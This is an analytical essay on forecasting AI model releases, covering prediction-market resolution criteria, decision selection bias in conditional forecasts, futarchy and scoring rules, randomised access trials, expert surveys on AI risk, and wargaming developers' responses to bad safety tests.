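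Both sites then wrote new questions based on the class of model. Kalshi's new contract covered models with either name, and it paid out on 1 September when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public. The older contract stayed open because Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted organisations. But Hari found that the price of its year-end version swung between 13 and 39 cents within an hour of the news, as some traders bought on the headline and others sold after reading the terms. Hari roughly estimated the chance of a Yes at 21%, with most of the uncertainty about which name Anthropic would use. The estimate assumed that there was an 85% chance of another launch in this class before January and that one public launch in four would carry the Mythos name.

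Forecasting a model's name is fine if that is what people want to know. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a separate question asked *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?*, and traders put the chance at 59% in April. Another question, Manifold (2026), did not make clear whether limited access counted as a release. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, its author ruled that the model had to reach the public. That was a sensible reading, but anyone who had already traded on the assumption that limited access counted had been forecasting a different event.

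After the June withdrawal, question writers had to decide what would count as restoring a model. For Mythos 5, Polymarket required only that one US partner or client regain access, even if Anthropic still excluded some nationalities. That question resolved Yes, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026). Its background text wrongly dated the release of Mythos 5 to April, when partners had in fact received Mythos Preview. A Manifold (2026) question about Fable 5 was stricter and did not count a return that excluded foreign customers. If the government had allowed access only for Americans, that would have counted as a restoration under Polymarket's rule but not under Manifold's.

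### A 30% forecast with two meanings

Tests can change between a forecast and its outcome, just as models can. In 2024 Anthropic published the results of dangerous-capability tests on its Claude 3 models. It included its teams' informal estimates of what might happen if testers spent three more months getting better at drawing out the model's abilities, with no further pretraining. The teams gave the model roughly a 30% chance of passing the "yellow line" for autonomous replication (the ability to keep itself running and spread without human help), a 30% chance of passing at least one of the yellow lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the one for hacking.

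A yellow line is a test result that Anthropic set as a warning, some way below the level it considered dangerous. If a model passed one, the company had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or new tests showing that the model was still below the dangerous level. The forecast was therefore partly about whether Anthropic would have to change its plans.

The forecaster Eli Lifland asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic acted as if the model had already crossed the line. A contributor to the estimates replied that people might be reading too much confidence into the 30%, because the contributor's own numbers allowed for uncertainty about which yellow lines Anthropic would develop for the next round. Lifland had not realised that the 30% was about the new tests. The report had referred to "our current ARA Yellow Line" (ARA is the autonomous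 replication category), though it also warned that the thresholds would probably change. The contributor added that colleagues might have had the current tests in mind where those were more stable.

So the 30% may have been an average of answers to two different questions. Suppose half the team gave 45% for the existing tests and the other half gave 15% for harder replacements. The average is 30%, which nobody on the team believed about either set of tests. Lifland's question about when to act would also have two answers, since a 45% chance of crossing a line already in force is a much stronger reason to prepare for a pause than a 15% chance under the harder tests.

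Anyone scoring the forecast later would have had to choose between several sets of rules. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reported that Anthropic introduced new capability thresholds in October 2024. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* examines that version. The company could have published two probabilities, one for the tests in the 2024 report and one for whatever tests were in force three months later.

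### A checklist for resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecast question. In the cases above, question writers mostly made mistakes in specifying which model they meant and who had access to it. The choice of source can also cause problems. Solflare's copy of the Kalshi contract named OpenAI as the source for verifying whether Anthropic had released Mythos.

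A company may also disclose an event after the deadline. Polymarket traders disagreed over whether a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy in May counted if the company announced it only later. According to The Defiant, $60 million depended on the answer, while versions of the question with later deadlines resolved Yes without dispute. A question about whether OpenAI would pause training by mid-August would have had the same problem, because the company disclosed its two-week pause only after it ended. Question writers should also check who rules on disputes. On Polymarket's international site, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote, while Kalshi decides disputes itself under rules it has filed with a US regulator.

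If a measure disappears, the question writer can replace it, void the question or pick a default answer. A Manifold question about models as capable as Mythos Preview depends on scores from several benchmarks. If fewer than three are still active, it resolves on those that remain, and if none is left it resolves N/A. The leaderboard question in Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* series resolves No if the leaderboard stays unavailable for a week after the model first appears on it. That default gives traders a definite payout, but it means missing data counts as evidence that the event did not happen, so N/A is usually better for judging forecasters.

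Voiding a question can also help when the facts are clear but the wording is not. After Cardi B danced onstage at the Super Bowl, Polymarket decided that this was a "performance", while Kalshi avoided ruling either way and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

| Item | What the author should write down |
|---|---|
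| Model identity | Whether the question follows a name, an underlying model or a class of models, and whether successors count |
| Access tier | Who must be able to use the model and by what route, whether one country is enough, and whether access must last until the deadline |
| Safeguards | Whether a version that refuses or reroutes some requests counts |
| Date of the plan | Which dated statement sets out the original plan, and whether later tests and thresholds replace the ones in force then |
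| Source | Whose evidence decides, who rules on disputes, and whether the announcement must also come before the deadline |
| Dropped measure | Whether a substitute decides, the question becomes void, or a default answer applies |

For the invented release, a question about the outcome whatever the developer does might read as follows.

> Will attackers using the model announced on 3 March cause at least $100 million of damage in a single cyberattack between 1 June and 1 December? Any version of the same underlying model counts, under any name and with any safeguards, whether the attackers had authorised access or used a leaked copy. The question still applies if the developer changes the release plan announced on 3 March. The answer will be based on the national cybersecurity agency's findings, if it publishes them by the following 1 March. If the agency stops publishing such findings, the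 question is void.

The question writer could turn this into the composite version by replacing the sentence about changes to the plan with "The question also resolves Yes if the developer has not opened the model to all subscribers by 8 June." The extra week keeps a short delay from counting as a retreat.

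## Forecasting the developer's response along with the outcome

The question drafted for the invented release covers serious damage whatever the developer does with its plan, so a forecaster has to predict the developer's response as well as the model's abilities. The earlier calculations went straight from the test result to the chance of an incident. Tests can be wrong, so a fuller calculation separates whether the model is dangerous from whether the test flags it.

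### Building the tree

The numbers below are again made up, and they replace the earlier ones. In March the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would greatly help an attacker. The developer's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of the others. The chance of a flag is therefore

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24.

Dangerous models account for 0.16 of the 0.24 probability of a flag, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. Without a flag, that chance falls to about 5%.

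If the test flags the model, the developer restricts the release to vetted organisations 75% of the time. Otherwise it doesn't, because its managers trust their safeguards or doubt the test. If the test doesn't flag the model, the developer still restricts the release 5% of the time, perhaps because it is short of computing power. A dangerous model carries a 30% risk of a serious incident if everyone can use it and 6% if only vetted organisations can. For a model that isn't dangerous, the risk is 1% either way.

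These assumptions give eight possible paths. The chance of each path is the product of the chances along it. Multiplying that product by the incident risk gives the path's contribution to the total.

| Model | Test | Release | Chance of path | Incident risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flag | Restricted | 12.0% | 6% | 0.72% |
| Dangerous | Flag | Broad | 4.0% | 30% | 1.20% |
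| Dangerous | No flag | Restricted | 0.2% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous | No flag | Broad | 3.8% | 30% | 1.14% |
| Not dangerous | Flag | Restricted | 6.0% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Not dangerous | Flag | Broad | 2.0% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Not dangerous | No flag | Restricted | 3.6% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Not dangerous | No flag | Broad | 68.4% | 1% | 0.68% |

The contributions add up to 3.9%, which is the forecast for anyone who only wants to know whether an incident will happen. Two fixed plans are useful for comparison. If the developer always released broadly, the risk would be

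0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 6.8%,

and if it always restricted,

0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 2.0%.

Restriction therefore cuts the risk by 4.8 percentage points, or a little over 70%. The developer's decision rule achieves about three-fifths of that reduction while restricting only 22% of releases. Most of the remaining risk comes from dangerous models that reach everyone. In about half of these cases the test missed the danger, and in the other half the developer went ahead despite a flag.

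### Why restriction seems to make no difference

Suppose a forecasting site asks two conditional questions in March: what is the chance of a serious incident if the developer restricts the release, and what is it if the release is broad? A forecaster who agrees with every number in the tree can answer both by adding up the relevant rows. Restricted releases make up 21.8% of the total probability and contribute 0.83 percentage points of risk, so the first answer is 0.83 / 21.8 = 3.8%. Broad releases make up 78.2% and contribute 3.04 points, so the second is 3.04 / 78.2 = 3.9%.

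Both answers are correct, and a well-calibrated forecaster would score well with them over many such releases. But a manager who compared them would conclude that restricting access is almost pointless, even though it removes more than two-thirds of the risk.

The two forecasts describe different sorts of models. The developer mostly restricts models that the test has flagged, so 56% of restricted models are dangerous, compared with 10% of those released broadly. Restriction greatly reduces the risk from restricted models, in this example to almost exactly the level of broadly released models. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker to begin with, so their higher death rate is not a reason to close intensive care units.

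The difference between the conditional forecasts and the causal effect is called decision selection bias. It arises because the developer acts on information that the forecaster did not have in March, here the test result. The developer's decision to restrict a release is therefore evidence about the model, and a conditional forecast combines that evidence with the effect of the restriction.

### Adjusting for the test result

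The cure is to ask about the test result as well. There are then four conditional forecasts.

| Test result | Share of models | Incident risk if restricted | Incident risk if broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 24% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| No flag | 76% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

After a flag, restriction lowers the risk from 20.3% to 4.3%. Without one, it halves an already small risk. To find the effect over all models, weight each row by how common the test result is:

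restricted: 0.24 × 4.3% + 0.76 × 1.3% = 2.0%

broad: 0.24 × 20.3% + 0.76 × 2.5% = 6.8%.

These are the risks under the two fixed plans. The misleading 3.8% and 3.9% are averages of the same four numbers with different weights. Flagged models make up 83% of restricted releases but 8% of broad ones. The corrected calculation gives flagged models a weight of 24% in both cases.

Epidemiologists know this method as the g-formula. James Robins developed it in the 1980s, partly out of his experience of adjusting patients' treatments as their condition changed. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain it with an event tree much like the one above. Patients with HIV may get a drug at two times, and shortly before the second, doctors measure their CD4 cells. The count affects both the doctors' next decision and the patient's chance of survival.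 To find out what would happen if every patient got the drug both times, Robins deletes the doctors' treatment probabilities from the tree and keeps everything else. For a release with a single decision, the formula is

P(incident if always restricted) = Σ P(incident | test result, restricted) × P(test result),

where the sum runs over the possible test results. The developer's 75% and 5% do not appear in it.

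A forecaster who has built the whole tree can replace 75% and 5% with 100% instead of using the formula. The formula is more useful to someone who has only other people's conditional forecasts, or the records of past releases, and wants to know the effect of restriction.

The formula works only if the forecaster knows everything that influenced the developer's decision and also affects the outcome. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that if doctors choose treatments based on signs that nobody recorded, nobody can learn the treatment's effect from the data. Nobody can use the data to test the assumption that every such factor is known, and *Causal Inference* warns that it will always be wrong to some extent.

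Suppose the public learns only that the test flagged the model, while the developer's staff have read the full transcripts and can partly tell real dangers from false alarms. They restrict 90% of flagged models that are dangerous and 45% of those that are not, which still averages 75%. The forecasts after a flag are then 5.0% if the release is restricted and 8.7% if it is broad, instead of 4.3% and 20.3%. Reweighting gives 2.2% for restricted release and 4.0% for broad release, a gap less than half the size of the true effect. So as long as developers tend to hold back the models they privately find more worrying, even a forecaster who has allowed for the published test result should expect the remaining bias to make restriction look less useful than it is.

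The formula also requires examples of both decisions after every test result, a condition that *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* calls positivity. If a developer always restricted after a flag, there would be no record of a flagged model on general release, and the 20.3% could only come from judgement or from a model of how attackers behave.

A staged release is harder to forecast because the developer decides on the second stage partly from evidence produced by the first. The same problem arises in studying probiotics for very premature babies, since earlier doses may affect a baby's condition, which then affects later treatment. *PROTECT-Preterm*, a plan for a study of such babies, uses the g-formula because standard regression methods can't handle this feedback. For a three-stage release, a forecaster would similarly need the probability of each early result given the access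 already allowed, not just one overall probability that the test goes badly.

### Whether conditional markets can guide a decision

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional markets to help them make decisions. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a company's share price, and the exchange cancels their bets unless the organisation makes a particular decision. Comparing the prices for two decisions is supposed to show which is better. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

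Hanson himself raised the problem of decision selection bias. His example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the shares would be worth in either case, but the board will know exactly when it decides. The share price conditional on each choice therefore reflects only the cases in which that choice turns out to be better. In his example, the traders' best information favoured dismissal, but the market price was higher conditional on keeping the executive. Hanson chose this example to be as bad as possible, and after trying many other patterns he concluded that the problem was rare.

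Hanson's remedies aim to ensure that traders know as much as whoever decides. In 2002, in *Conditional Markets*, he recommended letting decision-makers and their advisers trade, telling traders when the decision would come, and using the prices from just before it. Another remedy is to make a few decisions at random. A decision-maker might roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to choose the policy. Traders would bet on the outcome conditional on a double one, so the choice would reveal nothing about what the decision-maker knows.

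Critics thought this understated the problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, described a society that is governed by such markets and makes the wrong decision because of the bias. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, in which people who take a vitamin may be healthier for reasons unrelated to the vitamin. Dynomight later called the flaw in futarchy fundamental. On this view, letting the market make the decision would not solve the problem, because cancelled bets change what a sensible trader will pay.

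Dynomight's thought experiment uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a particular coin lands heads. A day before trading closes, the organisers reveal whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. After trading closes, they flip the coin with the higher price and cancel all bets on the other.

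Coin A is slightly the better choice on what traders know at the start, but they should pay far more for B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A, and anyone who bought B will get a refund. If B is the heads coin, the buyer wins $1. Even if the organisers flip the wrong coin 5% of the time, a fair early price for B is about 96 cents:

(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96.

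When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment with real traders, they bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But by the time the market closed, after the reveal, the prices reflected the true chances.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the early prices were badly biased, but replied that this happens only when new information arrives between the price and the decision.

Dynomight also described a second version, in which traders don't know when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers settle the market at once and a 1 in 30 chance that they reveal coin B's nature. Before any reveal, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, so if the organisers settle the market then, they flip B even though A is more likely to land heads. Hanson agreed that these prices are biased until the decision is made. He suggested splitting such a choice into a series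 of decisions, each with its own market and with waiting as a third option.

Hanson is right about when the bias arises, and his conditions seem achievable for a board that votes on a fixed date, but they describe AI releases in 2026 poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models in private, and the most important information often reached outsiders with the decision or after it. Some decisions also had no fixed date, and nobody trading on Fable 5's public release could have known when the government would step in. Because outsiders lacked this information, it is safer to treat any public conditional forecast about a release like an observational study, as Dynomight suggests. Such a forecast can still be evidence about the effect of restricting access, but it needs the adjustments an epidemiologist would make.

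Random decisions would help, but how much depends on which releases the question covers. Hanson suggests that a market-run organisation randomly refuse about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because random refusals do less harm than random adoptions. In the tree, this means restricting 5% of the releases that the developer had decided to open. If forecasters are still asked about all restricted releases, their forecast moves only from 3.8% to 3.4%, because most restrictions still follow a flag. A reader of Hanson's post made the same objection. If the question covers only the releases that went into the lottery, the forecasts are 1.5% for those it restricts and 3.9% for the rest. The difference is the true effect of restriction on models that the developer considers fit for release.

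However, the lottery would restrict only about one release in 26. The exchange would cancel nearly all bets on what happens after a restriction, so traders would have little reason to research that case.

### Paying for honest forecasts

So far the forecasters have been honest. But they may have reason to misreport their beliefs if their forecasts affect the decision, even when nobody has private information about what the decision-maker will do.

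*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. A market puts the chance of a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but scores only the forecast for the option the company picks. If the expert is honest, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert pretends wind is hopeless, the company will choose solar, and the expert will earn money for correcting the solar forecast.

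Something similar could happen before an AI release. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a broad release would be much riskier than other forecasters think. If the evaluator says so and the developer restricts the model, the forecast for a broad release goes unscored, so the evaluator profits from the warning only if the developer ignores it.

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a scoring method can always reward honesty if and only if every available action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. Their method divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If a developer has a 5% chance of releasing broadly and a 95% chance of restricting the release, the method multiplies scores by 20 for a broad release and by about 1.05 for a restricted one. A forecaster's expected score is then the same as if the forecasts for both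 actions were certain to be scored, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, and it treats each forecast separately. Someone who forecasts repeatedly might still mislead others early on to profit from correcting them later.

The theorem requires the developer to choose at random, with probabilities that it knows and can use in the scoring. The 75% and 5% in the tree give both decisions some chance after either test result, but they do not meet this requirement because they describe an outsider's uncertainty about what the developer will decide.

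Releasing flagged models by lottery would be hard to defend. If the developer would otherwise have restricted all of them, releasing 5% broadly would add 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 percentage points to the risk of a serious incident from each flagged model. Lowering the chance of release reduces the danger but raises the payments. At a 1% chance, payments are multiplied by 100, and as the chance approaches zero, the developer's maximum possible payment grows without limit. Hanson's random refusals are much safer because they only restrict models, but for the same reason they don't give forecasters an incentive to be honest about what would happen if a flagged model were released.

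Researchers have looked for ways around the requirement. The 2014 paper shows that a decision-maker can ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay so that the expert does best by naming the action the decision-maker would most prefer. This works without a lottery if the decision-maker wants the best result on average, though it does not require the expert to reveal how risky each action is. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), experts report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the other reports replaces the lottery, and a fixed rule can turn the reports into a decision.

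*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a proxy and lets the decision-maker act on their forecasts without randomizing the decision. For an AI release, the proxy would have to be something that becomes known whether or not the developer restricts the model, so that the forecast can be scored either way. One candidate is whether a second team of testers, working for another month, will get the model to carry out a complete attack on a realistic network. However, the developer would still have to judge for itself how a successful test translates into real incidents.

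### What AI developers could do

The simplest improvement is for developers to publish the information behind a decision before they make it. In the tree, announcing the flag alone replaces a useless comparison of 3.8% and 3.9% with a useful one of 4.3% and 20.3%. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August, but not with GPT-6.1. Developers will have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the attacks a model carried out. They could still publish the level of the result, how confident they are in it and which other considerations matter, such as a shortage of computing power.

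Forecasting just before the decision also helps, because it leaves less time for new information to arrive. After the test report is finished and before its leadership meets, a developer could collect forecasts for a broad release, a restricted release and a delay. Public markets are badly suited to this because the developer would have to publish everything first. It seems more realistic to run a private round among staff and outside evaluators with the kind of access METR already has at Anthropic. The managers who make the decision should take part or disclose their reasons. Otherwise, the forecasters will try to guess those reasons and the bias will return.

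A developer can also randomise the order of access without exposing anyone to a model it considers unsafe for them. Suppose it has vetted 150 organisations, excluding any that should not have the model, and can admit only 75 this month. If it chooses those 75 by lot, any later difference between the two groups is due to early access or chance. The other 75 get access later.

Researchers already randomise access to AI on a small scale. Active Site tested how access to language models affected novices' work in a biology laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the trial's results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After the forecasters learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a noticeably narrower range. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed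 Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning models run faster.

Some organisations that win an early place will not use it, and some that lose may get access through a partner. Comparing actual users with non-users would bring back the selection problem. *Causal Inference* describes a standard correction, which is to divide the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by the difference in their use of the model. If winning a place raises use by 60 percentage points and raises the share of organisations that find a serious flaw in their software by 30 points, the estimated effect of using the model is 30 / 60 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. This requires that winning a place affects outcomes only through use of the model, and that the effect of use is fairly similar across organisations.

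With 75 organisations in each group, the lottery could probably distinguish between rates of 20% and 40%, but not between 20% and 25%. It could not measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. The comparison also assumes that one organisation's access does not affect another's results. The tutorial on treatment regimes notes that this assumption can fail with vaccines. It would often fail with cyberattacks, because someone who misuses the model at an early organisation may attack a company in the other group. Randomising the order of access is therefore better for measuring benefits and problems among users than harm to everybody else.

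### What surveys have asked

Forecasters can write better conditional questions without waiting for developers. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey in which they asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in general forecasting) what would follow from particular test results.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The organisers defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much relative growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The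 experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Neither group thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would be very informative, because many forecasters already expected it to happen by 2027.

The groups disagreed much more about the consequences for society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

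METR treats these results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

Conditioning on a test result avoids the worst of the selection problem, because nobody chooses the result the way a developer chooses to release a system. But the main questions didn't specify what developers and governments would do next. Superforecasters gave human intervention as one reason to doubt that acceleration would lead to disaster, so part of their disagreement with the experts may have been about how people would respond rather than what the AI could do. To separate the two, a follow-up could ask how likely developers would be to restrict the system after such a result, and how likely a disaster would be with and without the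 restriction.

A larger study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), came closer to this. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers.

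The last two forecasts assume the same AI capability, so the difference between them is much closer to a causal effect than a plain comparison of worlds with and without safeguards. The wording still allows for some selection, because governments might pass a screening law only after a narrow escape. An expert who imagined that would give a higher risk than one who imagined a law passed as a precaution. Adding "suppose that the law takes effect in January 2027, for reasons unrelated to any new evidence of danger" would remove most of that ambiguity.

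### How much the 75% matters

The developer's response to a flag is probably the number in the tree that forecasters know least about. If r stands for the chance that it restricts the release after a flag, and everything else stays the same, the overall risk is

6.75% − 3.84% × r.

Each ten-percentage-point change in r therefore changes the risk by about 0.4 points. The table also includes the two simple conditional forecasts, which don't use the test result.

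| Chance of restricting after a flag | Overall risk | Forecast if restricted | Forecast if broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

In every row, restriction actually lowers the risk from 6.8% to 2.0%. The conditional forecasts show this effect correctly only in the first row, where the developer restricts 5% of releases whatever the test result. As the developer responds more reliably to its tests, the forecasts make restriction look less useful, and above a response of about 77% they make it look harmful. If a developer with a 90% response took that row's forecasts as advice and opened every release, its risk would roughly double, from 3.3% to 6.8%.

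The developer's response affects the overall forecast about as much as the quality of the test does. A test that caught every dangerous model would reduce the risk from 3.9% to 3.2% if the developer still restricted only 75% of flagged releases. Keeping the existing test and restricting every flagged release would reduce it to 2.9%. The 5% chance that the developer restricts an unflagged release matters much less, since setting it to zero would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk.

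With the rough figure of two in three from the 2026 cases, the overall risk is 4.2%. If the true figure is nearer one in two, the risk is about 4.8%. A forecaster who can't decide between them can use the average of the plausible values for r. Because the formula is linear in r, this gives the same answer as calculating the risk for each value and averaging the results.

That shortcut fails if the developer's response is correlated with the other numbers in the tree. Suppose a rival's launch makes the developer less willing to hold back and also leads it to rush its safeguards, which makes a broad release more dangerous. The forecaster then needs separate trees for the cases with and without a rival launch, each with its own response probability. The forecaster might estimate those probabilities from past conduct or a wargame.

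## Using wargames to learn how developers might respond

A forecaster can use the 2026 record to estimate roughly how often OpenAI and Anthropic pull back after a bad result. But if the invented developer's May test had shown that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, there would be almost no precedents. A wargame lets the forecaster watch people decide whether to pull back in that situation before a real developer has to.

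### Running a game about one release decision

The organiser starts with a narrow question, such as what the developer might do between a bad test in mid-May and the planned release on 1 June. Each group has five players, and each gets a page of information that the others don't see.

| Role | What only this player knows | What the player might do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | The test transcripts, some of which look like false alarms | Recommend a course, ask for more tests, threaten to resign |
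| Chief executive | The company will run short of cash by autumn without new subscribers | Release, restrict, delay or find another way out |
| Rival | Its own comparable model is three weeks from launch | Launch early, wait, propose that both companies hold back |
| Regulator | A criminal group has been trying to get hold of such a model | Ask questions, issue a public warning, order a halt |
| Major customer | Its contract lets it leave if the model is late | Press for access, offer to help with testing, walk away |

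The organiser reveals early results on a timetable. In the first turn, the safety lead and chief executive learn that the test flagged the model. In the second, a journalist obtains the result. Players talk to whomever they like and then write down their moves in secret. The facilitator works out the consequences and tells each player only what their character would notice.

In a debrief afterwards, the facilitator asks the players why they made their choices, which options they rejected, and what would have changed their minds. If the chief executive held back mainly because the customer threatened to leave, the forecaster can learn little from the result about a developer with no such customer.

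A simple game is usually better for forecasting because the organiser needs to run it many times. The research organisation RAND keeps its AI exercises to two hours and asks for no preparation, so that it can repeat them with different audiences (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

### Umpires and rulebooks

Someone has to decide what the players' moves lead to, which wargamers call adjudication. Early Prussian wargames settled each fight with tables and dice, but in the 1870s the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping most of the rules and letting an experienced umpire decide. Wargamers still distinguish between rule-based and free adjudication.

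In a release game, a rule might say that if a dangerous model is released to everyone, a roll of 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-sided die means a serious incident. Such rules make runs comparable and stop the organiser from steering events. But no rulebook will cover a chief executive who decides to sell the model to a single government. A free umpire, who decides outcomes by judgment, can handle that, but two umpires may rule differently, and one who thinks restriction is wise may unintentionally make broad releases go badly. Similar bias affects AI systems that grade other AI systems, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies wargamers' adjudication practices to them.

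For a forecast, it seems best to follow a fixed script up to the developer's decision and use a free umpire after that. Every group then faces the same choice, and the players can still do something unexpected. The forecaster should count only the players' decisions, because the designer sets the odds of what follows. For example, if three in ten broad releases of dangerous models end in an incident during the games, that is because the designer assigned a 30% chance of an incident to the die roll.

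### Branches and sequels

Military planners prepare for changes of course with branches and sequels. A branch is an alternative within the current plan, for use if circumstances change. A sequel is a plan for the next stage, chosen according to how the current stage turns out.

The invented developer could write a branch that releases the model only to vetted organisations on 1 June if the test flags it. The sequels might be to admit ordinary subscribers after six months without incident, to withdraw the model after a serious incident, and to keep access unchanged for three more months if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's April plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first was part of a sequel to the narrow release of Mythos Preview.

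A wargame can test whether people would stick to a plan's prepared branch. If the players acting as chief executives in most groups abandon the branch as soon as the rival launches, the developer knows that it needs a stronger commitment or a better branch, and the forecaster knows not to treat the written plan as certain.

### Whether games can predict decisions

Many wargaming scholars are cautious about using games to predict what people will do. Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), presents games as a way to explore how people make decisions. The same game can go differently each time, so a single run shows only one possible outcome. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games can produce knowledge, but more about what could happen than what will. RAND takes a similar view of its AI exercises. Girven, who works on them,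 says their goal is preparedness, not prediction.

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested role-playing in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). The paper begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the rival companies. The executives ignored the results because they were so far from what they believed, but a manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

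Green described real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and asked them to choose the actual decision from a short list. The role-players, mostly students, read about their own role and then the conflict, and acted it out in groups until they reached a decision or about an hour had passed. Other students read the same material and predicted the decision without acting it out. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 sent usable forecasts. Across six conflicts, role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and the other students 28%.

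Critics suggested that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. In response, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: a dispute over one employee's pay, a corporate takeover, and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. It also dropped one of the original six because the parties didn't interact. The table shows the combined results.

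| Method | Number of forecasts | Average accuracy | Conflicts in which the most common forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing by students | 105 | 62% | 7 of 8 |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% | 3 of 8 |
| Students' unaided judgement | 354 | 31% | Not given |
| Choosing at random | – | 28% | – |

One of the eight conflicts is fairly close to a release decision. A committee of managers at British Steel (disguised as "Zenith") had to decide whether to buy zero, one or two new plants. The managers had conflicting interests, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Ten of 17 role-playing groups (59%) chose the same option as the real committee, compared with 22% of the game theorists.

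Green's critics disagreed about which way the design was biased. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thought that the original study favoured game theory, so game theory's advantage over unaided judgement might be an illusion. Green's reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), argued that none of the critics' concerns weakened the case for role-playing. But Green accepted that the game theorists may not have built any formal models, in which case the experiments tested the experts rather than the theory. Green also acknowledged that eight conflicts is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 8 runs from 53% to 98%.

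The short lists of possible outcomes are a bigger problem for anyone forecasting an AI release. Green or others wrote most of them after the conflict had ended, so they knew which outcome to include. A forecaster in March doesn't know the outcome and might leave it out. In early June 2026, few lists of what might happen to Fable 5 would have included the government's export-control order.

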